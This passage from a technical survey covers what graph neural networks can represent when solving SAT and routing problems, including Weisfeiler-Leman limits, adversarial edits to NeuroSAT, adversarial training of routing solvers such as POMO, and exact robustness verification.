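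Their network also gives the same output if $\neg P$ replaces a predicate $P$ throughout the problem. Each link between a predicate and one of its occurrences carries a sign $g$, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether the occurrence is negated. In simplified form, the predicate's state $s$ changes in each round to

$$s^{\text{new}}=\tanh\big(A\,s+B\,\operatorname{avg}(g\,x)\big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices and $x$ is the message from an occurrence. The state of every predicate starts at zero. Replacing $P$ with $\neg P$ reverses every $g$, and since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$ and the formula has no constant term, it also reverses $s$. Literals receive the product $g\,s$, in which the two reversals cancel, so nothing else in the network changes.

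The design loses some information about argument order because it records only neighbouring pairs. The literal $R(a,b,a)$ contains the pairs $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$, and so does $R(b,a,b)$, so the contradiction $R(a,b,a)\land\neg R(a,b,a)$ has the same graph as the satisfiable formula $R(a,b,a)\land\neg R(b,a,b)$. Olšák and colleagues mention this loss and consider it acceptable.

The network nevertheless guided a prover better than a method with hand-designed features. After one round of training, the prover leanCoP solved 13,300 problems with the network and 8,920 with the older method. After three rounds, the gap had narrowed, with totals of 14,002 and 10,959. In a separate test, the network correctly predicted the names of about 65% of the original symbols from structure alone, so the way a symbol is used carries much of the information in its name.

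If a prover drops symbol names and builds a separate graph for each clause, the graphs no longer show when two clauses share a predicate. *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by first running the network once on the whole problem, with one shared node per symbol. The resulting states become the symbols' starting states in the separate clause graphs. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) uses a similar first step in the prover Vampire. It also requires the network to ignore names, since a name shared by two problems in its benchmark is a coincidence. The network helped Vampire solve 20% more unseen problems than the strategy the network first learned from. Newer provers also leave out names. For example, the network in *Imitation Learning for Connection-Tableau Construction* (2026) receives only a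 symbol's kind and its number of arguments.

### Changes that no graph absorbs

All these designs protect against changes to names, order or sign, but not against changes to the structure of a formula. For example, $a\lor(b\land c)$ and $(a\lor b)\land(a\lor c)$ are logically equivalent, but FormulaNet's graph has one ∨ node for the first and two for the second.

Converting every formula to conjunctive normal form first would remove this particular difference, since multiplying out the first formula gives the second. But multiplying out can make a formula enormous. For 20 pairs $(a_i\land b_i)$ joined with "or", it produces $2^{20}$ clauses, more than a million. Shorter conversions add variables, and their result depends on how the original formula was written.

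Even in conjunctive normal form, adding a resolvent to a formula changes its graph but not its meaning. For example, adding $v_2\lor v_3$ to $(v_1\lor v_2)\land(\neg v_1\lor v_3)$ adds a node and two edges to the graph. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, such clauses made the difference between perfect-looking and chance-level results for NeuroSAT.

A representation that stayed the same under every such change would have to solve a hard problem, just as a fast test for logical equivalence would. A network that gave equivalent formulas the same output would give all unsatisfiable formulas the same output. If it never gave that output to a satisfiable formula, it would decide satisfiability without error. With a fixed number of message-passing rounds, it would do so in polynomial time.

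Cardillo and colleagues state that every network of their design is "equivalence invariant", meaning that it gives the same output for any two logically equivalent formulas. They give no proof, and the three clauses above are a counterexample. Removing $v_2\lor v_3$ gives a logically equivalent formula with fewer clause nodes, and a network of their design can count clause nodes. The claim also conflicts with their next theorem, that some network of this design separates any two formulas with distinguishable graphs. In their abstract, they describe the result more modestly as stability under reordering of clauses and variables, which is correct.

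Differences in encoding may also explain why trained provers transfer poorly. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained Vampire's name-independent network separately on four problem libraries. Training on the Mizar library raised the number of unseen Mizar problems solved from 1,543 to 3,101 out of 5,000. But on libraries they had not been trained on, the networks did worse than Vampire without any network. The only exception was a network trained on a mixed library that included Mizar problems, and its advantage on Mizar disappeared when the researchers left those problems out of training. They suspect that the networks had adapted to how each library translates its problems into logic, for instance how it expresses that a variable stands for a number, but inspecting individual problems has not confirmed this. Training one network on all four libraries took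 17 days and largely solved the transfer problem.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

Ignoring names has a price, because a network that cannot identify nodes by name may be unable to tell two different graphs apart. The Weisfeiler-Leman test gives the exact limit for message passing. It starts by giving nodes of the same type the same colour, and then repeatedly refines the colours:

$$\chi^{\text{new}}(v)=\big(\chi(v),\;\{\!\{\chi(w):w\in N(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

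Here $\chi(v)$ is the colour of node $v$, and the double braces denote an unordered collection in which repeats count. Two nodes keep the same colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours' colours match. If the graph has several types of edge, the test compares the neighbours along each type separately. The procedure stops when a round no longer splits any group of equally coloured nodes. If some colour then occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are different.

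On the path A–B–C, all nodes start with the same colour. After one round, A and C have a colour that means "one neighbour" and B has a colour that means "two neighbours". In a triangle, all three nodes have two neighbours and still share one colour, so the test distinguishes the triangle from the path.

Message passing cannot distinguish more than colour refinement can. Suppose that nodes with the same colour have the same state at the start of a round. If two of them still have the same colour after the round, they had equal states and received equal collections of messages, so the network computes the same new state for both. This holds in every round and for any weights. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, the readout receives the same collection of states from both and gives the same output.

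### Six clauses that defeat every message-passing network

Peltonen and Wattenhofer give a small pair of formulas for which this happens. Each has three variables and imposes three conditions, each written as two clauses.

| Satisfiable formula | Unsatisfiable formula |
|---|---|
| $x_1=x_3$: $(x_1\lor\neg x_3)\land(\neg x_1\lor x_3)$ | $x_1=x_3$: $(x_1\lor\neg x_3)\land(\neg x_1\lor x_3)$ |
| $x_1\ne x_2$: $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$ | $x_1\ne x_2$: $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$ |
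| $x_2\ne x_3$: $(x_2\lor x_3)\land(\neg x_2\lor\neg x_3)$ | $x_2=x_3$: $(x_2\lor\neg x_3)\land(\neg x_2\lor x_3)$ |

The assignments 101 and 010 satisfy the formula on the left. The formula on the right is unsatisfiable because it requires $x_1$ and $x_2$ to both equal $x_3$ and also to differ from each other.

In both formulas, every literal occurs in exactly two clauses and has one negation edge, and every clause contains exactly two literals. The test therefore never splits the two starting colours, and both graphs end with six literals of one colour and six clauses of the other. Every message-passing network thus gives both formulas the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

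The graphs do differ as a whole. Each clause joins two literals, so it can be treated as a link between them. In the satisfiable formula, the links form one ring of six literals: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $\neg x_1$, $\neg x_2$, $\neg x_3$ and back to $x_1$. Making every second literal true satisfies all the clauses. In the unsatisfiable formula, the links form two rings of three. Each ring needs at least two true literals, so the formula needs at least four, but three variables always give exactly three. At each node in either graph, the network can detect only that the node has two neighbours in its ring, not how long the ring is. The pair that Cardillo and colleagues found works the same way, with six variables that must differ from their neighbours around one ring of six or two rings of three.

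Peltonen and Wattenhofer define 3-regular formulas, in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, yet the test gives the same result for all 3-regular formulas with the same number of variables. A message-passing network can therefore only guess satisfiability from the formula's size.

### The whole hierarchy

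Stronger versions of the test, called $k$-dimensional tests, colour every ordered list of $k$ nodes, at first according to which of the nodes are joined by edges. They then refine each list's colour by replacing each node in the list with every other node in turn and collecting the colours of the resulting lists. Each increase in $k$ allows the test to distinguish more graphs. Higher-order graph neural networks imitate this procedure.

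Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed $k$ is enough to decide satisfiability. For every $n$, there are two formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that the $n$-dimensional test cannot tell apart. The formulas have at most three literals per clause, and their size grows linearly with $n$.

The proof starts with a connected graph in which every node has three edges. It expresses as a formula the task of giving each edge a direction so that every node has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge is outgoing at exactly one end, so the nodes' counts of outgoing edges add up to the total number of edges. If that total is odd, the task is impossible, because even numbers cannot have an odd sum. If it is even, the task is always possible. Starting from arbitrary directions, one can repeatedly pick two nodes with an odd number of outgoing edges and reverse every edge on a path between them.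 Each reversal corrects both nodes and leaves the others even or odd as before.

Four nodes all joined to one another have six edges. If A, B and C each point to D, and A points to B, B to C and C to A, then A, B and C each have two outgoing edges and D has none. The formula that encodes this task has 12 variables and 28 clauses and is satisfiable.

The second formula differs only by a twist in one edge, which now counts as outgoing at both ends or at neither. The sum becomes 7 or 5, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The two formulas look alike near any single node, and the contradiction appears only in the sum over the whole graph. With four nodes, a test with a larger $k$ would still find the difference. For larger $k$, the proof uses graphs that cannot be split into small pieces without removing many nodes. Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed in 1992 that the $k$-dimensional test cannot detect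 a twist in such graphs.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that setting variables one at a time, as some solvers do, does not in general break the symmetry. If the $k$-dimensional test cannot separate two formulas, then for any setting of up to $\lfloor k/2\rfloor-1$ variables in one, some matching setting in the other leaves the ordinary test unable to separate them. At $k=20$, this covers any choice of up to nine variables.

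### Planar, random and industrial formulas

Some families of formulas have no such pairs. For example, the four-dimensional test distinguishes all planar graphs, which are graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges. Every formula can be translated into a planar one that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. But the translation is impractical, because it adds 9 variables and 20 clauses for each crossing, and the number of crossings can grow with the square of the formula's size. The test also takes a lot of computation, since it has to colour 100 million lists for a graph of 100 nodes.

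To find out how often the ordinary test is too weak in practice, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas and coloured their literals. A message-passing network that outputs an assignment must give literals of the same colour the same value. They therefore added clauses that force these values to be equal and used a classical solver to check whether the formula was still satisfiable. If it was not, no such network can output a satisfying assignment, regardless of training. The table shows the results for several families of formulas. The first two are randomly generated, and the others come from the annual SAT competitions.

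| Formulas | Still satisfiable | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random, three literals per clause | 2,149 | 2,149 |
| Groups of connected nodes in random graphs | 2,059 | 2,100 |
| Argumentation | 16 | 16 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 42 |
| Scheduling | 7 | 35 |
| Multiplier circuits | 0 | 11 |

Overall, only 234 of 448 competition formulas passed. Random formulas usually needed only three or four rounds of colouring, because their literals occur in different numbers of clauses, which quickly distinguishes them. Industrial and hand-crafted problems, by contrast, often contain many interchangeable parts. Researchers mostly train and test learned solvers on random formulas, where this limit hardly ever applies.

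Passing the test means the literals are distinguishable enough for a correct output to be possible. This is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a network that produces that output. The results also exclude competition files larger than 10 megabytes, so they may not hold for the largest industrial formulas.

### Blindness, fragility and hardness

The attack on NeuroSAT exposed a different weakness, in which the network's answer changed although the correct answer stayed the same. On the pair with six clauses, the network cannot change its answer even though the correct answer changes. Better training might remove the first kind of error, because it depends on the weights. The second occurs with any weights, so only a different input or architecture can remove it.

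An attacker can turn the satisfiable formula into the unsatisfiable one just by exchanging $x_3$ and $\neg x_3$ between the last two clauses. The network cannot distinguish the two formulas, so its prediction stays the same. This is an extreme case of over-robustness, which can be mistaken for robustness.

NeuroSAT's failures under attack are also unlikely to come from differences it cannot detect. On formulas from NeuroSAT's own generator, with about 25 variables, two rounds of colouring were almost always enough to pass Peltonen and Wattenhofer's test, and NeuroSAT runs for 26 rounds. This result covers only unedited formulas, and the attack's edits could in principle have made some formulas more symmetrical.

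Whether a network can tell two formulas apart is also a separate matter from how hard they are to solve. The six-clause pair is easy to solve by hand, and fast algorithms exist for all formulas with two literals per clause, yet no message-passing network can tell its two formulas apart. The four-dimensional test distinguishes all planar formulas even though their satisfiability problem is NP-complete, because distinguishing two formulas does not require determining which of them is satisfiable.

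### Random labels and higher-order networks

One way to remove the blindness is to give each node random numbers as part of its starting state. Nodes that looked alike now differ, so a network could in principle follow a ring of literals and notice whether it returns to its starting point after three steps or six. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, prove that this removes the limit entirely for graphs of bounded size. For any function $f$ that does not depend on the numbering of the nodes, and any $\epsilon,\delta>0$, some message-passing network with random labels produces an output $X(G)$ such that

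$$\Pr\big(|f(G)-X(G)|\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

for every graph $G$ up to the chosen size. The theorem covers satisfiability, but the network may have to be enormous, and the proof does not show how to train it.

The guarantee of identical outputs weakens in exchange. Reordering the clauses does not change the probability of each answer, but two runs on the same formula can give different answers. A robustness test therefore has to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of a new random draw.

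Abboud and colleagues tested the idea on 600 pairs of formulas. Each pair contains one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, which the ordinary test cannot tell apart but a higher-order test can.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GCN | 50% |
| GCN with random labels | 96.6–98.0% |
| 3-GCN, which uses all groups of three nodes | 99.7% |
| 1-2-3-GCN-L, which uses only connected groups | 50% |
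| PPGN, another higher-order network | 50% |

The range for random labels covers four ways of drawing them. The network that uses only connected groups failed because the formulas in a pair differ in disconnected groups. PPGN can separate the pairs in theory but did not learn to do so.

The networks with random labels took more than 100 passes through the data to train, compared with about 10 for the 3-GCN, because they also had to learn not to depend on the particular labels drawn. But the 3-GCN needs far more memory. For a graph of 50 nodes, it stores 64 numbers for each of the 19,600 groups of three nodes, or 1,254,400 in total, while a network with random labels stores 3,200.

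Randomising only part of the starting state helps. Abboud and colleagues added some pairs that an ordinary network can separate, and the fully randomised network stayed below 60% accuracy on those because its starting states no longer distinguished literal nodes from clause nodes. A network with half of its starting numbers randomised classified both kinds of pair perfectly.

Random node labels make little difference on ordinary random formulas. Cardillo and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 small formulas with random labels on none, half or all of the nodes. With the same loss function, the best accuracy was 79% in all three cases. This would be expected if message passing can already distinguish most random formulas. The result leaves open how much the labels would help on competition formulas.

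## Training solvers to withstand edited instances

One common defence for citation and social networks cleans the graph before the neural network processes it. It compares the features of each pair of linked nodes, such as the words in two papers, and deletes the edge if they are too dissimilar. This suits graphs in which most edges join similar nodes, because attackers do much of their damage by linking nodes of different classes.

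The defence does not carry over to formulas. Literals and clauses are different kinds of object, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar. NeuroSAT starts all literals from one state and all clauses from another, so a similarity test would give every edge between a literal and a clause the same score and delete either all of these edges or none.

Deleting an edge removes a literal from a clause. As long as no clause becomes empty, this can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable but not the reverse. A filter that deleted the wrong edges would therefore cause false "unsatisfiable" answers.

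Cleaning also serves a different purpose in citation networks, where a defender treats the attacker's links as errors and wants the class that the paper had without them. An edited formula contains no errors to remove, and a good solver should find the answer to the formula as edited. The direct approach is to train the solver on such formulas.

### Training on the worst edits

Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the worst permitted edit as harmless as possible:

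$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,Y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{P}(x,Y)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,h(\tilde x,x,Y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training instances, and the inner maximum is the attack defined earlier. Each training step attacks some instances using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the edited instances, whose correct answers come from $h$.

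An attack only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained solver may still fail on edits that the attack missed. Training also becomes much slower, because an attack with 500 gradient steps needs roughly 500 times as much computation as one ordinary training pass over the same formula. Researchers therefore usually start with a working solver and train it only briefly on edited instances.

### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

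In image classification, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unedited pictures. Geisler and colleagues prove that a sound perturbation model makes this conflict avoidable in principle. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a solver $f$ on unedited instances, and $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ its average loss under the worst permitted edits. They argue by contradiction, but the proof also has a direct form:

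1. Leaving an instance unedited is always permitted, so the worst loss is at least the loss on the original. Therefore $R_{\text{adv}}(f)\ge R(f)\ge 0$ for every solver.
2. A solver that is correct on every original and edited instance has $R_{\text{adv}}=0$, because $h$ always returns a correct answer.
3. If the network can represent such a solver, the lowest possible value of $R_{\text{adv}}$ is 0, and any solver that minimises $R_{\text{adv}}$ reaches it.
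4. By step 1, that solver also has $R=0$, so it is as accurate as possible on unedited instances.

A solver can answer every unedited instance correctly and still fail on edited instances that are absent from its training data.

Step 2 depends on soundness, as NeuroSAT's training pairs illustrate. The two formulas in a pair differ only in whether one literal is negated, and their correct answers are opposite. If an attacker may negate that literal and the edited formula keeps its old label, each formula appears with both labels. The table shows how often two networks would count as accurate and as robust on such a pair.

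| Network | Accurate | Robust, with old labels | Robust, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on both formulas | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Same answer for both formulas | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With the old labels, training for robustness favours the worse network. With correct labels, the conflict disappears.

Gosch and colleagues prove a parallel result for classifying a node that has just been added to a graph. They minimise the ordinary error plus a penalty for adversarial and over-robust examples, both defined relative to the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error and has no adversarial or over-robust examples, since it never disagrees with itself. A classifier that differs from it on a non-negligible share of graphs has a higher ordinary error, which the penalty cannot offset because it is never negative. Therefore, if the network can represent the Bayes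 classifier, every solution to the combined problem is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight of the penalty. The proof assumes that exact ties between the classes have probability zero.

This objective has to include the ordinary error. A classifier that always chooses the opposite of the Bayes classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions only count nodes where the two classifiers agreed before the edit. In the block model with $K=1$, this classifier would be right 8.3% of the time.

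### What the proofs assume

Both proofs require a network that is expressive enough. If no available network is perfect, minimising $R_{\text{adv}}$ can lower accuracy on unedited instances. Suppose training can produce only two solvers, one with 95% accuracy on unedited instances and 40% under attack, and another with 90% and 60%. Adversarial training should then produce the second, which is five percentage points less accurate on unedited instances.

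The network only has to solve formulas from the training distribution and their permitted edits. In principle, a network can do this for formulas of limited size, although it might have to be enormous. Some formulas also have symmetries that prevent any message-passing network from telling them apart, but these are rare among the random formulas used for training.

Geisler and colleagues also assume enough computation to find the best weights. Gradient training does not guarantee this even if good weights exist.

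Finally, their proof assumes that the lowest possible error is zero, which is reasonable for yes-or-no problems because every instance has a definite answer. Gosch and colleagues' result does not need this assumption and allows for a Bayes classifier that makes mistakes. Trained solvers are far from the ideal in either proof. NeuroSAT misclassifies about 11% of unedited formulas like those in its training data, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how further training will affect it.

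### Fine-tuning NeuroSAT

To test adversarial training, Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for its usual 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, then for ten more while attacking 5% of the training formulas. Overly severe edits harmed the network, so they limited edits to satisfiable formulas to 1% of the literal occurrences, down from 5%. As a control, they trained another network on 10% more unedited formulas. The table shows the accuracy of all three networks.

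| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unedited | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, random edits | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables, unedited | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, random edits | 78.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
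| 3–10 variables, unedited | 92.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| 100–300 variables, unedited | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| SATLIB | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on attacked formulas without lowering it on unedited ones of the same kind. It also helped on formulas much larger than those in training, where adding 10% more training data made little difference. This comparison is not exact, because fine-tuning increased the training time by 17%. Training a network for ten more epochs on unedited formulas would show how much of the gain came from the edits.

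SATLIB, a public collection of benchmark formulas, was the exception. Accuracy there fell by 2.4 percentage points, but the ordinary network's results varied by about three points between training runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning improves accuracy under attack only slightly. The fine-tuned network scores four points above the 50% that a constant answer would score on the smaller formulas, and more than five points below 50% on the larger ones. Geisler and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that NeuroSAT is not expressive enough. The attack used in training may also have been too weak, because the test attack could make five times as many edits to satisfiable formulas.

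### A group of routing solvers

Adversarial training had a much larger effect on routing solvers, but it also made them worse on unedited maps. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied POMO, an attention-based network that builds a tour one city at a time. The attack moves the cities in the direction that makes long tours more likely. On 1,000 maps with 100 cities, adversarial training reduced the optimality gap under attack from 35.8% to 0.33%. However, the gap on unedited maps rose from 0.14% to 0.37% with 100 cities, and from 0.74% to 2.15% with 200.

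To avoid this trade-off, they train three copies of POMO together. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 64 ordinary maps.
2. Attack each map separately with respect to each copy, which gives 192 attacked maps.
3. Make another 64 by attacking, at every gradient step, whichever copy currently finds the shortest tour. This targets the group as a whole, because a map is only hard for the group if its best member fails.
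4. Let a small network, called the router, score all 320 maps for each copy. Each copy trains on the 64 maps with its highest scores.
5. Measure how much the group's best tour on each map has improved, and reward the router accordingly.

After training, all three copies solve each new map without the router, and the user keeps the shortest tour. This works because the user can compare tour lengths. If three copies of NeuroSAT gave different answers for a formula, the user couldn't tell which was right unless one of them produced a satisfying assignment.

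The next table shows optimality gaps on problems with 100 cities or customers. For the attacked columns, the researchers reran the attack against each trained solver. The method in the fourth row trains on both ordinary and attacked problems and gives harder ones more weight.

| Solver | Tours, ordinary | Tours, attacked | Vehicle routing, ordinary | Vehicle routing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
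| One network, ordinary training | 0.144% | 35.803% | 1.209% | 3.983% |
| One network, adversarial training | 0.365% | 0.330% | 1.456% | 0.935% |
| Three networks, adversarial training | 0.255% | 0.243% | 1.256% | 0.809% |
| Three networks, mixed and weighted | 0.135% | 0.316% | 1.085% | 0.848% |
| Three networks with a router | 0.118% | 0.217% | 1.073% | 0.769% |

The group trained with the router had the smallest gap in every column. Part of its advantage over a single network comes from keeping the best of three tours, which alone lowered the gap of adversarially trained networks on ordinary maps from 0.365% to 0.255%. The copies also specialised, with one doing best on ordinary maps and another on attacked ones. Removing the router from training hurt performance more than removing the attack on the whole group.

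The improvement carried over to maps with other arrangements of cities. When the researchers rotated some of the cities about a corner of the map, the gap was 0.47% for the original POMO, 0.64% after ordinary adversarial training of one network, and 0.19% for the group. But the group took 85 hours to train, compared with 32 hours for three networks without a router. When trained for about as long as the group, those three networks still had a gap of 0.246% on ordinary maps, so longer training alone does not explain the difference.

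Zhou and colleagues also explain why some defences for images do not suit routing. TRADES, for example, penalises a network if its outputs for the original and the edited input differ. This makes sense when both inputs have the same correct answer, but moving a city can change the best tour. TRADES would be easier to justify for NeuroSAT, since the edits used against NeuroSAT preserve the answer.

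### A fixed pool of hard instances

*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* applies adversarial training to solvers that balance several goals. It attacks the original solver once, for many preferences among these goals, and stores the resulting instances in a pool. The solver then trains on equal shares of new ordinary instances and pool instances.

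The method also looks for preferences that the solver handles badly. For each batch of instances, it picks a preference, slightly alters the weights of the goals in several ways, and trains on the version with the highest score

$$\max_k\; \lambda_k\,|f_k-z_k^*|$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $f_k$ are again the weight and the cost for goal $k$, and $z_k^*$ is an ideal cost. Suppose a solution's two costs are 4 and 6 above the ideal. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 3. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, it is 3.3, so the method prefers the second pair. This example also reveals a weakness, because the score rose although the solution did not get worse. The method may therefore select preferences that simply put more weight on an expensive goal.

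The study reports better performance on hard instances and on instances from unfamiliar distributions. Making the pool once reduces computation, since the attack does not have to run during training. But the pool contains only instances that were hard for the original solver. Training changes the solver's weaknesses, and an attack on the new weights may find instances unlike any in the pool.

### Training a rule inside an exact solver

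Another option is to use the network only where its mistakes cannot make the answer wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduce AdaSolver in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*. AdaSolver trains a network to guide branch and bound on mixed-integer linear programs, in which one minimises a linear cost under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers.

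Branch and bound first solves an easier version of the problem that ignores the whole-number requirement. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 2.6, the solver can split the problem into one case where it is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. Several variables usually have fractional values, so a branching rule chooses which to split on. The split removes only fractional values, so it loses no valid solution whichever variable the rule picks. A poor choice only makes the search longer, but under a time limit this can lead to a worse final solution.

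AdaSolver represents each problem as a graph with a node for every variable and every constraint. A second network edits this graph by hiding variables, constraints or edges, much as a real schedule changes when a machine breaks down or a rule no longer applies. Whether to hide a node is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so the editing network learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for changing a graph $G$ into $\tilde G$ is

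$$r = F(\tilde G)-F(G)-\beta\,\|e(G)-e(\tilde G)\|$$

where $F$ is the branching network's loss, $e$ is the network's internal representation of a problem, and $\beta=0.01$. The last term discourages edits that change the problem too much. An edit that leaves no valid solution gets a reward of minus infinity, and a further network discards edited problems that look too unlike the originals.

These edits can change the best solution unpredictably, but training does not require knowing that solution. In one version, the branching network imitates strong branching, an accurate but slow rule that can also be run on the edited problem. In another, the network learns directly from how quickly the solver makes progress. Both versions require running the solver on edited problems, which is unnecessary with the sound and efficient edits for formulas.

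Liu and colleagues report that AdaSolver reduced solving time by roughly 35% compared with the solver's standard branching rule. With 1% of the training instances, it took roughly 40% less time than a comparable graph neural network trained without the edits. Some test problems were five to ten times as large as those in training. The shorter solving times show that the edits helped AdaSolver transfer to unfamiliar problems, but they do not measure how it performs under attack.

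Liu and colleagues also prove that their bound on the error for unfamiliar problems improves if the edits reduce the distance between the training and test distributions to a third or less. Nobody can check this condition in advance if the test problems are unknown.

### Why the trade-off appears in practice

The losses that Zhou and colleagues observed on ordinary maps do not contradict the theorem, because a perfect solver would have no gap on either the original or the edited maps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Geisler and colleagues' method of adding cities avoids the trade-off because it is sound and efficient, and they test other attacks instead. But a lack of soundness does not explain the trade-off they found. POMO learns from the actual lengths of its tours, so training never rewards a wrong answer, even when nobody knows the best tour.

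A more likely reason is that the training did not minimise the quantity in the theorem. Step 1 of the proof requires the solver to do at least as badly on the attacked instance as on the original. In training, Zhou and colleagues' attack takes a single gradient step and keeps the result, whether or not the solver does worse on it. After adversarial training, a single network had a gap of 0.365% on ordinary maps and 0.330% on attacked ones, so the attack did less damage than leaving the maps unedited. Training only on attacked maps therefore improved the network mainly on those maps, and nothing in the objective preserved its performance on ordinary ones.

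The results for mixed training support this explanation. On maps with 200 cities, three adversarially trained networks had a gap of 1.88% on ordinary maps. When training also included ordinary maps and gave harder ones more weight, the gap was 0.68%. Fine-tuning NeuroSAT on formulas of which 95% were unedited did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary formulas.

Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the network's limited capacity. Capacity may contribute, since three networks did better than one, but adding parameters alone was not enough. When they trained a single network with 3.64 million parameters instead of about one million, it still had a gap of 0.335% on ordinary maps and 0.406% on attacked ones.

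### Rerunning the attack

A defence can look successful because it has learned to handle one particular set of attacked instances, so Zhou and colleagues attacked each solver again after training. The group with a router had a gap of 0.236% on maps made to fool the original POMO and 0.217% on maps made to fool its own members, so the gains held under a new run of the same attack.

However, an attack that can use a solver's own weights should do at least as much damage as one made for a different network. This one did less, which suggests that the search was weak. The test also attacked the members of the group one at a time, so the other two could still find a good tour. The attack from step 3 of the training procedure, which targets the best member at each step, would be a stricter test.

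The vehicle routing results have the same flaw as those for the single network. The group's gap was 1.073% on ordinary problems and 0.769% on attacked ones, but its average gap under the worst edits must be at least 1.073%, because an attacker can leave a problem unchanged. Keeping the original problem whenever an edit fails to increase the gap would correct this error without a better search for edits.

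## Proving that no allowed edit changes the output

When an attack fails, the network may still be wrong on an edit that the search never tried. A certificate rules this out by proving that no edit allowed by the perturbation model changes the output. Attacks give an upper limit on accuracy under the worst edits, and certificates give a lower limit, because every correct answer with a certificate stays correct.

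*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) classifies certificates by whether they are white-box or black-box, and by whether their guarantee is certain or holds with a stated probability. A white-box certificate analyses the weights of a particular network, while a black-box one uses only its outputs. The paper's own method is white-box and covers changes to the training data. For edits made after training, the main options are exact verification, which is white-box and certain, and randomised smoothing, which is black-box and usually probabilistic.

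### Bounds and branching on three edges

Exact verification writes the network and the permitted edits as constraints and asks whether any edit satisfies them all. Consider a network with one round of message passing that classifies a node with three neighbours, whose values are 6, 5 and −2. The attacker may delete up to two of the three edges. Let $e_i$ be 1 if edge $i$ stays and 0 if the attacker deletes it. The network adds the remaining values to get $s$, computes a score of $\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)$, and outputs "yes" if the score is above ½. On the original graph, $s=9$ and the output is "yes". A successful attack is a solution to

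$$e_i\in\{0,1\},\quad e_1+e_2+e_3\ge 1,\quad s=6e_1+5e_2-2e_3,\quad \max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)\le\tfrac12$$

If these constraints have no solution, the output is certified.

The quickest test computes bounds. With one deletion allowed, $s$ lies between 3 and 11, so the score is at least 3 and the output cannot change. With two deletions, $s$ lies between −2 and 11. Each of the two terms in the score can then be 0, so the lower bound on the score is 0 and the test is inconclusive. The bounds include $s=0$, although no permitted graph produces it.

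Branching settles the matter by fixing one edge at a time and recomputing the bounds:

| Case | Deletions left | Range of $s$ | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 stays | 2 | 4 to 11 | 4 |
| Edge 1 deleted | 1 | −2 to 5 | 0, so split again |
| Edge 1 deleted, edge 2 stays | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Edges 1 and 2 deleted | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The three settled cases cover all seven permitted graphs, so the output is certified. If the third value were −5 instead of −2, deleting edge 1 would leave $5-5=0$, and the search would return this deletion as an attack.

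*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) uses this network to prove that verification is hard. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of $n$ given positive whole numbers add up to a target $t$. In the proof, the node has one neighbour for each number and one more with value $-t$, and an edit may delete up to $n$ edges, so at least one stays. Some permitted edit then makes the network output "no" exactly when some of the numbers add up to $t$. Subset sum is NP-complete, so no known fast method verifies even this one small network on every graph.

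### GNNev and Roblight

Earlier exact tools passed the whole problem to an integer-programming solver. One of them, SCIP-MPNN, handles only networks that sum their messages. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced GNNev, which also covers networks that take the maximum or the mean.

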